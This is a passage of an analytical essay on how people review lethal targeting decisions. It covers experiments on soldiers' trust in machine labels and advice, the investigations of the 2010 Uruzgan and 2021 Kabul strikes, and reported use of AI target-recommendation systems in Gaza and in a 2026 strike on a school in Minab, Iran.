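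These were soldiers making a military decision, so the finding carries more weight than a survey of the public would. But willingness to approve a strike does not measure accuracy. If the software chose the wrong target, a soldier was right to refuse to strike it, and calling that refusal aversion would be misleading. The closing of the gap also does not establish that the extra detail improved anyone's judgment. An explanation can make a reviewer think harder, as the three researchers believe it did, but it can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. To distinguish these effects, an experiment would have to include wrong recommendations with explanations that make them sound right.

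Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. In his example, a human-led process identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates fifty in a day. Even reviewers who rejected every wrong recommendation could then approve far more destruction than before. He presents this as a theoretical argument, and his experiment did not test it. Evidence on whether soldiers are still sceptical at the fiftieth target of the day would have to come from the records of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran.

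### Recognising a weapon

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy decided whether to shoot strangers in video clips. The trainees played a gunner operating a weapon by remote control from a shelter 500 metres away. In each clip, which lasted about 20 seconds, somebody approached or walked past the gunner's colleagues and produced a gun, a camera or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse. Some clips carried text labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. In the first round 54 trainees watched clear clips, and in the second another 27 watched darker, blurred ones.

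The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. The trainees relied on what they saw, and they were very bad at recognising the camera, which had an unusual shape. When a figure wore military clothing and had a wrong label, trainees had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly in the clear clips if the figure held a rifle, but 32% if it held the camera. In the blurred clips the chances were 87% and 20%, so in both sets of clips trainees usually shot the person with the camera.

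Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to fire. They report that decisions in the clear clips were correct 96% of the time when holding fire was right and 69% of the time when shooting was right. But they sorted these figures by what participants had decided, which is the only reading that fits their other estimates, so 31% of the shots in those clips were at somebody without a gun. The trainees were also overwhelmingly confident, even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred clips than with the clear ones.

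Labels may still make a difference. In one comparison using the blurred clips, taking away a wrong label lowered the estimated chance of a correct decision from 87% to 70%, though with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first error, and software that made fewer errors might keep their trust for longer.

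Trainees learned in the briefing that civilians in the area carried weapons and that a weapon did not identify an enemy. However, the scoring counted every shot at somebody who produced a gun as correct, and participants remarked that the enemy always behaved in an obviously hostile way. The experiment therefore tested whether they could recognise a gun held by someone hostile. They never met an armed man who meant no harm, and the possible presence of such men makes the gathering on the dirt road so hard to judge.

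More senior officers say they would be selective about when to trust a machine. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description to estimate how much each one matters. The officers placed more trust in AI for strategic decisions if it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the view that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The survey is weaker evidence than the aircraft task, though, because an officer who values human control in a survey may still approve whatever the software recommends at the end of a long shift.

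### Reading people from another society

None of these experiments required any knowledge of the society of the person on the screen. Psychologists have mostly used simpler material, such as photographs of faces, to study how people judge foreigners.

Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled 97 studies with about 22,000 participants in *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition* (2002). Participants typically looked at a face or heard a voice and chose the emotion from a list. They recognised emotions from other cultures much better than chance, but they were about nine percentage points more accurate when the person expressing the emotion belonged to their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact, and members of minorities judged the majority's emotions more accurately than the majority judged theirs.

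The psychologist David Matsumoto objected that few of these studies could isolate the effect of culture. A fair test requires every group to judge every other group from equally clear expressions. If a study's American photographs show stronger expressions than its Japanese ones, for instance, the scores will partly reflect that difference.

Exposure to a society seems to help people judge its members' emotions. In *When Familiarity Breeds Accuracy* (2003), Elfenbein and Ambady compared Chinese people in China and the United States, Chinese Americans, and Americans without Asian ancestry. The more exposure participants had to the society of the person in the photograph, the faster and more accurately they judged the expression. Chinese Americans' results followed their exposure rather than their ancestry. This suggests that people who have lived in a society will read its members' expressions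 better than people who only share its ethnicity, which may matter to armed forces that recruit interpreters from emigrant families.

A nine-point disadvantage is modest and gives little support to the idea that a foreign soldier cannot see fear in a mother's face. But seeing that two elders are angry would not tell a viewer what they were arguing about. A machine might do worse than a foreign soldier, but these studies did not test machines.

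Remembering faces is a separate skill, which matters at a checkpoint or in a search for a particular man. Christian Meissner and John Brigham reviewed 39 articles, covering nearly 5,000 participants, in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (2001). Participants were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was of their own race, and 1.56 times as likely to claim wrongly that they had seen an unfamiliar face if it was of another race. A soldier who makes the second error could detain or shoot the wrong man.

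Contact helped much less here, explaining only about 2% of the variation in Meissner and Brigham's analysis. Singh and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with twenty more years of data in *Does Cross-Race Contact Improve Cross-Race Face Perception?* and found a correlation of −0.15 between contact and the disadvantage, which is again about 2%. They found some evidence that contact matters more in childhood than in adulthood. On these figures, a year of patrolling a valley would do little to stop soldiers confusing one villager with another. The relationship was strongest where experimenters had arranged the contact, so deliberate training might do more than being there. Face memory matters less for a remote crew, because a camera high overhead seldom shows a face clearly enough to remember.

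Dress can be visible when a face is not. In *The Turban Effect* (2008), Christian Unkelbach and colleagues had participants in Australia play a computer game in which they were supposed to shoot armed figures and spare unarmed ones. They shot more often at figures in Muslim headgear. They had enough local knowledge to recognise a turban, but seeing one still made them more likely to shoot. As with rifles, a reviewer would also need to know how many civilians in the district dress that way.

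None of the experiments described here varied both the participants' familiarity with a society and the advice they received from a machine. A researcher could show the same footage of armed gatherings to people who know the district and people who don't. Software would label each gathering a council or a group of fighters, sometimes wrongly, and the researcher would record who noticed the errors. The results would help a force decide whether its review needs someone from the district or another lawyer.

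### Killing from another room

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s included a test of how distance from a victim affected obedience. He told volunteers to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks, which were in fact fake. When the man was in another room and could be heard only when he pounded on the wall, 65% of the volunteers continued to the highest voltage. When he sat in the same room, 40% did, and when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate, 30% did. Each version had 40 participants.

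Abraham Rutchick and colleagues studied killing more directly in *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (2017). Participants operated a machine that they believed killed ladybirds, although no insects died. Those who operated it remotely through a video link chose to kill more than those in the same room as the machine.

Both results suggest that distance makes people more willing to do harm, but neither experiment reproduces a drone crew's position. Many people who would readily kill an insect in person would not kill a human being from any distance, and laboratory volunteers have no rules of engagement or colleagues under fire. When Milgram moved the victim farther away, volunteers also could no longer see him and heard much less of him. A drone crew cannot hear the people below, but it may watch them in close-up on a screen for hours and see the bodies afterwards,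 so it may be psychologically much closer to them than the physical distance suggests.

Willingness to kill is also different from accuracy in identifying threats. The man in Milgram's experiment had done nothing wrong and the ladybirds were harmless, so participants never had to work out whether the victim was a threat. A remote crew that is readier to fire will kill more civilians if it mistakes a council for a war party, but its readiness may only mean that more fighters die if it has identified its targets correctly and nobody else is near them.

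## Investigations of strikes approved by remote crews

Before two American strikes, people thousands of kilometres away watched civilians for hours and came to believe the civilians were preparing an attack. A person approved each strike, so requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented either. The official inquiries traced how the mistakes arose and, in the first case, who noticed them in time.

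### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

American special forces and Afghan troops were preparing to search the village of Khod, in southern Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, when aircraft spotted vehicles nearby before dawn. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) lists the people who tracked the vehicles for more than four hours. A Predator crew in Nevada filmed them, video analysts in Florida studied the footage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship watched until fuel ran low. The special forces were on the ground nearby.

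The three vehicles carried more than 30 civilians from poor villages in neighbouring Daikundi province. Most were Hazaras, a largely Shia people whom the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety, according to *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory published on Geographical Imaginations. Some of the men hoped to find work in Iran. Other passengers were students, shopkeepers, or parents taking children to visit relatives.

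Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US Army. Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, in Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the night from McHale's file of more than 2,000 pages. The analysts in Florida typed what they saw into a chat room, and a mission coordinator in Nevada read it aloud to the Predator's pilot. The pilot radioed an air controller in Khod, who told the ground commander. The commander had to decide whether to attack, but he was miles away and could not see the vehicles.

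The analysts first reported a child at 5:36 a.m. and reported two children at 5:38. The sensor operator, who controlled the camera, did not believe that Afghans would have children out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. He told the controller about two "possible" children, although the analysts' messages, as an officer later read them to McHale, contained no such doubt. After sunrise the crew estimated that the children were about 12, then called them early teenagers. The analysts revised their count to one adolescent. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

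The number of men also raised suspicion. At 5:36 a command post logged a report of 43 to 55 people with weapons, in two groups, and helicopter crews later set out expecting 35 to 50 Taliban. Sometime after 7:30 the analysts counted 21 "military-age males" and no women, though women were on board. The Predator crew had started using that phrase when they thought they saw a rifle. McHale wanted the armed forces to drop the phrase because it implied that every adult man was a fighter.

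At 6:17 the travellers stopped and got out for the dawn prayer, as any observant Muslim might have done. The sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban did, and the mission coordinator predicted that the travellers would do something "nefarious". When the crew saw no weapons, it explained this away by supposing that the men had hidden them under their loose clothing or left them in the vehicles.

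People who knew the area contributed to the mistake. Afghan troops with the special forces said that nobody drove down from there at night with headlights on, and that the vehicles were bringing reinforcements, as they had seen happen before. The controller believed from experience that anyone with a vehicle in such a poor district belonged to the Taliban or had their support.

Shortly before seven, two F-15 jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were trying to outflank his unit. An analyst in Florida wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The Predator crew never gave the controller her assessment. The pilot later said he had thought it safer for the troops if he did not assume that the vehicles were leaving. The vehicles had been about 5.5 kilometres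 from Khod at the start and were about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked.

Soon after eight, a military lawyer at the Kandahar command post, Captain Brad Cowan, watched the video and advised that there weren't sufficient grounds for a strike. He saw no hostile act or intent and told McHale that a few rifles proved little because everybody in the country had a weapon. His commander agreed to have Apache helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them.

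The ground commander did not know about this plan. He had intercepted radio messages about fighters gathering, and his men reported that women and children were leaving nearby villages. He concluded that the enemy was surrounding him and cleared two Kiowa helicopters to attack.

The shots came from the Kiowa helicopters, not the Predator. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Two command posts then waited 12 hours to report the likely civilian deaths, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) noted.

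McHale found that the Predator crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless, and he called its reporting inaccurate and unprofessional. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition forces, reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior ones and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew.

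The crew's commanding officer objected that the air controller had been eager to strike from the start. There is evidence for this in Type Investigations (2013), which quotes the controller telling the gunship crew that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". But one of McHale's investigators counted 13 passages in which the Predator crew altered the analysts' assessments to favor an attack. Gregory thinks both criticisms have merit, because the crew adopted a belief that others already held and strengthened it.

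The video was good enough for an analyst and a lawyer to have well-founded doubts before anyone fired. A sharper camera therefore probably would not have saved the travellers, but a direct line from either the analyst or the lawyer to the ground commander might have.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August, while American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians there. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said that his forces then received, within 36 hours, more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats. One recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

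On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that McKenzie's staff had linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and two men got out and collected a bag. A strike cell in Qatar, which directed the attack according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, had the drones follow the car for the next eight hours.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation that the American Civil Liberties Union represents. He drove to the aid organisation's office. At about the time he and two other men were unloading bags and jugs there, the Americans received a report that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

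In the afternoon, several men loaded the car with what the strike cell took for explosives. The New York Times later obtained security camera footage from the office that showed Ahmadi and a colleague filling containers with water.

Ahmadi dropped off three passengers one by one and at 4:51 backed into the courtyard of his home, about three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to the car, and the strike cell assumed he was an accomplice. The missile hit two minutes later and killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

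Lieutenant General Sami Said, the U.S. Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved, and found no violation of law. The Air Force's public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the civilian deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes Said as saying that people could also have interpreted the same intelligence as benign. Janes reported that he did not question the intelligence itself but thought the mistake was connecting it to that house and that car. White Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the match was weak evidence, as a rifle would be in a district where many civilians carry one. There were more than 60 reports, so almost any car followed all day would probably have matched one of them by chance.

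McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, because the cell had followed the car for eight hours. Yet in the same briefing he said that extreme time pressure had prevented his forces from developing an extended pattern of life. General Said thought the time was too short to reach sound conclusions, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* contrasts his view with McKenzie's. Both views have some merit, because eight hours is long enough to record a man's errands but too short to learn whether they are part of his daily routine.

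Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report that there was also evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch, but the people directing the strike had not seen it. The unusually large fireball seemed to confirm that the car had held explosives. McKenzie's investigators later concluded that the most likely cause of the fireball was a propane tank behind the car.

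Said's recommendations included procedures to reduce confirmation bias and a review of how strike cells check for civilians. The Air Force has kept his full report secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in Kabul or Qatar raised doubts, as the analysts in Florida did in 2010.

### The Civilian Casualty Files

The New York Times published a much larger collection of cases, *The Civilian Casualty Files*, in December 2021. Azmat Khan and her colleagues used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain more than 1,300 of the American military's own assessments of reports that air strikes had harmed civilians. The records covered the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. They also visited nearly 100 places where strikes had killed or injured people and interviewed survivors.

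Crewed jets carried out many of these strikes, but the people who approved them were usually far from the target and relied heavily on surveillance video, as in Uruzgan and Kabul. Officers repeatedly interpreted ambiguous behaviour as hostile, as when they took ordinary men on motorcycles for fighters about to attack. They also repeatedly approved strikes on buildings after watching too little video to know who was inside. In a 2015 case from the Iraqi city of Ramadi, observers saw a man dragging a heavy object into a building that they believed Islamic State was using. A later review concluded that the object was probably a child.

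Some errors involved local customs. Officers sometimes concluded that a building contained no civilians because nobody had appeared outside, when families were inside, sleeping through the day during the Ramadan fast or sheltering from the summer heat. Watching longer at the same time of day would only have made the officers more confident in the wrong conclusion. Someone who knew how people live during the fast would have expected quiet streets.

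The military's assessors rarely visited the sites or interviewed survivors. They relied mainly on their own side's video and logs, so they could miss the same people the original observers had missed. The reporters partly corrected this by visiting sites, but they could reach only some of them and did not choose them at random.

### What kinds of mistake were these?

The table sorts the errors in the two Afghan cases by kind. Some errors could go in more than one row because a person under pressure is more likely to misread a custom.

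| Kind of error | Uruzgan | Kabul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural misreading | The crew took the dawn prayer as a sign of the Taliban and loose clothing as a way to hide weapons | None that the public findings establish |
| Missing facts | Nobody knew who was travelling, or that women were on board | The strike cell did not know that it was watching an aid worker, or that children were in the courtyard |
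| Poor communication | The analyst's doubts and the lawyer's advice did not reach the ground commander | Said found breakdowns but published no details |
| Pressure to act | The commander feared encirclement, and others were eager to strike | The strike cell expected another bombing at any moment |

Misreading local culture did harm in Uruzgan, but correcting the mistake might not have stopped the attack. If a colleague had explained the dawn prayer to the crew, the ground commander would still have had the intercepted messages and a false report of where the vehicles were heading. The analyst who doubted that report needed a map, but no special knowledge of Hazaras. In Kabul, it would have been most useful to know what a particular office was used for. McKenzie said that his forces "now know" that an aid organisation worked there. Similarly, a neighbour could have identified the school in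 Minab.

The lawyer at Kandahar did use local knowledge when he gave little weight to the sight of rifles. But in February 2019, members of a Marine Corps strike cell mistakenly treated a two-way radio as suspicious. They were excited to find an Afghan man carrying one and had a drone follow him for six hours. The Taliban had destroyed the area's mobile phone towers, and many people there used such radios, according to Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover*.

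The Afghan troops at Khod complicate the case for involving local people in the process. They knew how fighters had moved, but apparently not why Hazara families might set out before dawn on a long journey to the highway. A force that asks local people for help needs to know what they are likely to know, and should ask them for innocent explanations as well as signs of danger.

### How often remote crews make these mistakes

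Case files cannot show how often such errors happen, because investigators usually open a file only after somebody reports that a strike harmed civilians. If a crew watches an armed gathering, realises that it is a council and does not strike, there is nothing to investigate. Nobody knows how many correct decisions of this kind crews make for each error. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) describes the data available to its researchers as ranging from robust to nonexistent.

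Larry Lewis, who helped to lead that study, later compared remotely piloted and crewed aircraft in *Drone Strikes: Civilian Casualty Considerations* (2013), using military records of incidents in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. He found that a strike by a remotely piloted aircraft was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a crewed aircraft. The data are classified and the government has released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how he counted strikes or casualties.

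Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, then head of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, suggested that the difference came partly from training. Commanders had given pilots of crewed aircraft clear instructions and practice in protecting civilians, and had given drone crews less. Rule changes probably also mattered for crewed aircraft. In the year after McChrystal restricted air strikes in July 2009, civilian deaths from them fell by more than a third, according to research by Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro cited in Geographical Imaginations. Coalition aircraft released more weapons in 2010 than in 2009, so the fall probably did not come from dropping fewer bombs.

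Other factors could help explain the tenfold difference. Drones may have had harder missions, such as hunting individuals who lived among civilians, while crewed aircraft more often attacked people who were already shooting at troops. A drone that stays overhead after a strike may also record victims whom a departing jet would miss. Without the classified records, nobody can tell how much of the difference these factors explain.

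The small number of drone strikes is another reason for caution. Remotely piloted aircraft released about 5% of the weapons that coalition aircraft used in Afghanistan in those two years (572 of 10,511), so a few bad strikes could have changed their rate of civilian harm considerably. Even if each of their weapons was ten times as likely to harm civilians as one from a crewed aircraft, crewed aircraft would still have been responsible for nearly two thirds of the releases that harmed civilians.

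Comparisons that sort strikes by the aircraft that fired can also mislead, because they leave out the harm that drone crews do when they find targets for others. The Uruzgan strike would count as an attack by crewed helicopters, even though the ground commander relied on what a remote crew told him.

Defenders of drones argue that long observation makes strikes more precise. A Predator can circle for hours, and its crew can wait for a target to move away from other people without being in danger. The commander of the Air Force wing that flew many of these aircraft said of his crews, "We own time." The ground commander at Khod was furious when fast jets arrived. He wanted slower aircraft because their crews could identify people better.

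Observation produced useful evidence in both Afghan cases. Analysts saw children in the convoy case, and the convoy was recorded turning away. The Kabul footage contained signs of children before the launch. The defenders are right that a drone can collect this information, but it cannot protect civilians if the crew dismisses it or fails to pass it on. Once people have decided what they are looking at, watching for longer also gives them more chances to find something suspicious.

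Having a crew on board does not solve this problem. In September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near the Afghan city of Kunduz, and villagers gathered to take the fuel. The pilots of two American F-15s saw the crowd on their screens and suggested flying over to scatter it. The German commander on the ground, about ten kilometres away, overruled them, and they bombed the site. Estimates of the number of civilians killed range from 60 to more than 140.

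McKenzie argued that the Kabul strike was a poor guide to future strikes in Afghanistan, because later crews would have time to establish a target's pattern of life. A few more days of surveillance might have shown that Ahmadi often drove colleagues to and from the same office. But the strike cell would still have had to find out what kind of office it was, and it could have learned that faster from someone who knew the street than from any amount of aerial video.

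## AI-recommended targets approved by people in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used decision-support systems, software that recommends targets and leaves approval to people. A person was nominally in the loop for every strike, but journalists and investigators have reported serious mistakes in both wars. Neither government has published its records of how it chose the targets.

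### From intercepted data to a list of names

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army bombed Gaza on a scale that required far more targets than its analysts had found in earlier wars. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, described how software had supplied these targets. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of the software.

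By their account, Lavender identified people using mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers supplied data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software learned which features those members shared. It then looked for those features in everyone else and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter. Officers set a cut-off score, and everyone above it went on the list, including suspected low-ranking fighters. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names. One officer said the number changed all the time because it depended on where they set the cut-off.

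In 2021, a commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published *The Human-Machine Team* under a pseudonym. The book gives examples of features a program like Lavender might use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. It is unclear whether Lavender used these features. As with carrying a rifle, their value as evidence depends on how many civilians share them. The war soon drove most of Gaza's people from their homes, and after that a man's frequent moves would have been very little evidence that he was a militant.

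Lavender's results also depended on its training data. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an army, so many people worked for it without fighting. A person who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that the scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If people label these rescue workers as fighters, the software will identify more people who resemble them as fighters.

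A second system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), identified buildings as targets. According to an earlier +972 report cited by The Conversation, it generated targets "almost automatically". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a machine had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. Shereshevsky's worry about the number of lawful targets was therefore less theoretical than his invented example made it seem.

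The Conversation describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a person on Lavender's list returned home, often to his family. A strike on a man listed by mistake could also kill his relatives. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter.

An officer's approval was the last step in selecting a target. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists in the early weeks of the war and did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone. One officer said he added nothing except a stamp of approval and spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

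The Israeli military disputes much of this. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted, it acknowledged that its intelligence officers use AI, but said the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. It denied having any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

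The army's and the six officers' accounts of the review could both be true, because an army can require independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. But their accounts of whether the software scored people contradict each other. The officers spoke in detail, and some of their statements were against their own interest. However, outsiders have no logs or documents to check what they said, and the officers mostly described the first weeks of a long war.

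### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

According to Abraham's sources, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand before it relied on the list, and found that about 10% were wrong. If that rate and the 20-second review applied to the whole list, then:

37,000 people × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

37,000 people × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours of review

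One officer could do 206 hours of work in about five weeks. These results are only rough estimates because the list grew and shrank, some reviews probably took longer, and the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it. The sample may also have understated the errors if the checkers used the same loose definition of an operative as the developers.

The table shows how much time a longer review would have taken a hypothetical team of 20 officers, each working eight hours a day.

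| Review per person | Total for 37,000 people | Time for 20 officers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Just over 1 day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | 19 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 116 days |

Reviewing each target for half an hour would have been slow for an army that wanted to strike within weeks, but a small team could have spent five minutes on each. The extra time would help only if reviewers could check original evidence, such as the recording of a phone call, rather than just reread the software's summary.

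Confirming that a target is male is a poor check. The armed wings have almost no women, so finding a woman on the list reveals a mistake by Lavender, but the check can't distinguish a fighter from any other man. One officer said most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones that had changed hands. A fighter might give his old phone to his son, an older brother or some other man, and Lavender would go on treating its user as the fighter. The new owner would pass the check because he is also male. So would the other people whom officers said Lavender wrongly marked, such as policemen, fighters' relatives, and men who shared a fighter's name and nickname.

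If 10% of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, which is a generous assumption, the check would remove 370 mistakes and leave 3,330 among the remaining 36,630 names. The error rate would fall from 10% to about 9%.

A neighbour might know who had the phone now, whereas an officer with a list had no quick way to find out.

These officers seem to have behaved quite differently from the soldiers in Shereshevsky's experiment, who trusted human intelligence officers more than software. Abraham's sources said the army treated Lavender's output almost as if it were a human decision. But participants in an experiment can refuse a strike without consequences, whereas these officers had a long list, commanders who wanted targets and permission to skip the checking. Even a sceptical officer may therefore have had little chance to act on his doubts.

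### Errors in translated Arabic

Software also translated much of the intelligence that officers in Gaza relied on. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of a translation error. He said the Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade also means "payment". A program chose the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation missed it at first. The officer happened to be there and noticed the error, which could otherwise have put people who had talked about payments on target lists.

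In the other mistake, the system had attached a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" to several people's files as the only incriminating evidence. The spreadsheet was an exam list naming at least 1,000 high-school students. The same officer caught this error too. He worried that young colleagues, some of them under 20, would jump to conclusions when they had to find targets quickly.

Human review worked in both cases because the reviewer understood the material. His rank or legal training would not have helped him identify the spreadsheet. But his account alone cannot show how often such errors occurred, and it would not include those that nobody caught.

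Better software might prevent some of these mistakes. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic calls and messages, because commercial models handled formal Arabic much better than everyday speech. A model trained on the dialect should mistranslate fewer words. It may still be unable to identify whether a young man who says he will join the fighters means it, and a reviewer who doesn't speak the dialect would find its mistakes harder to spot.

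In August 2025, the same three outlets reported that a leaked Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. Gaza's health authorities had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so the named fighters made up about 17%. The Israeli military disputed the figures. Even if accurate, the figures cover the whole campaign and do not measure Lavender's errors. Some of the dead were fighters the army could not name, and many civilians died in strikes on correctly identified targets because the army had decided to accept their deaths.

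### How a school in Minab stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Bloomberg published the fullest reconstruction in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times republished it as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources were anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who described a series of small failures over many years.

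The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American records classified the site as a Guard facility. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base were still one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image examined by Bloomberg shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

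The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least one American analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to MIDB, the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database record. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates by hand, and its automated replacement is years late.

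Reports differ on how old the information was. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from early 2019, but the playground was already visible in 2018. Either the imagery was more than seven years old, or it showed the school and the people looking at it did not recognise it as one. CNN's sources said much of the intelligence on the war's first targets was more than ten years old, which fits the first explanation better.

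Shortly before the war, analysts had thousands of records to update. According to a July 2026 CNN report, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), they began with mobile targets and those that most threatened American forces, and left many fixed sites unverified. This order made sense for protecting American troops, but it meant that a quiet building on the edge of a base would be among the last checked, even though a building's use can easily change over ten years.

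The targeting system warned its users that some records were old. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of the CNN report, a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could join the strike list. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so to save time, and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

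The Minab site then entered the Maven Smart System with its old classification. Maven, software from the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources for planning attacks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. Maven recommended the Minab site as a target for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said the system cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

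People still reviewed the list. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally take part, and The New Indian Express reported that confidence in the site's classification stayed high throughout. The reviewers apparently all relied on the same outdated record, so their agreement was little further evidence that the classification was correct.

The civilian-protection team at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, never reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and the Central Command team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. Bloomberg's sources said that the team's review was optional but had become routine, and that planners had also chosen to leave the team out.

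If checking one site for civilians takes half an hour, which is a guess, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours. Ten people could do that in just over six working days, but after the cut, one person would need about three months of weekdays. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about this site. But the team's work included mapping the civilians near a target, and a map of Minab should show its schools.

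No independent body has established how many people died in the school strike. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* carries an Associated Press report that Iranian state media gave a total of 168, most of them children. CNN took state media to mean 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In March, an Iranian-American journalist interviewed for Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* doubted the official toll because only the regime had confirmed it. The research group Airwars has since spent months documenting victims by name and age, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

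### Whether the software was to blame

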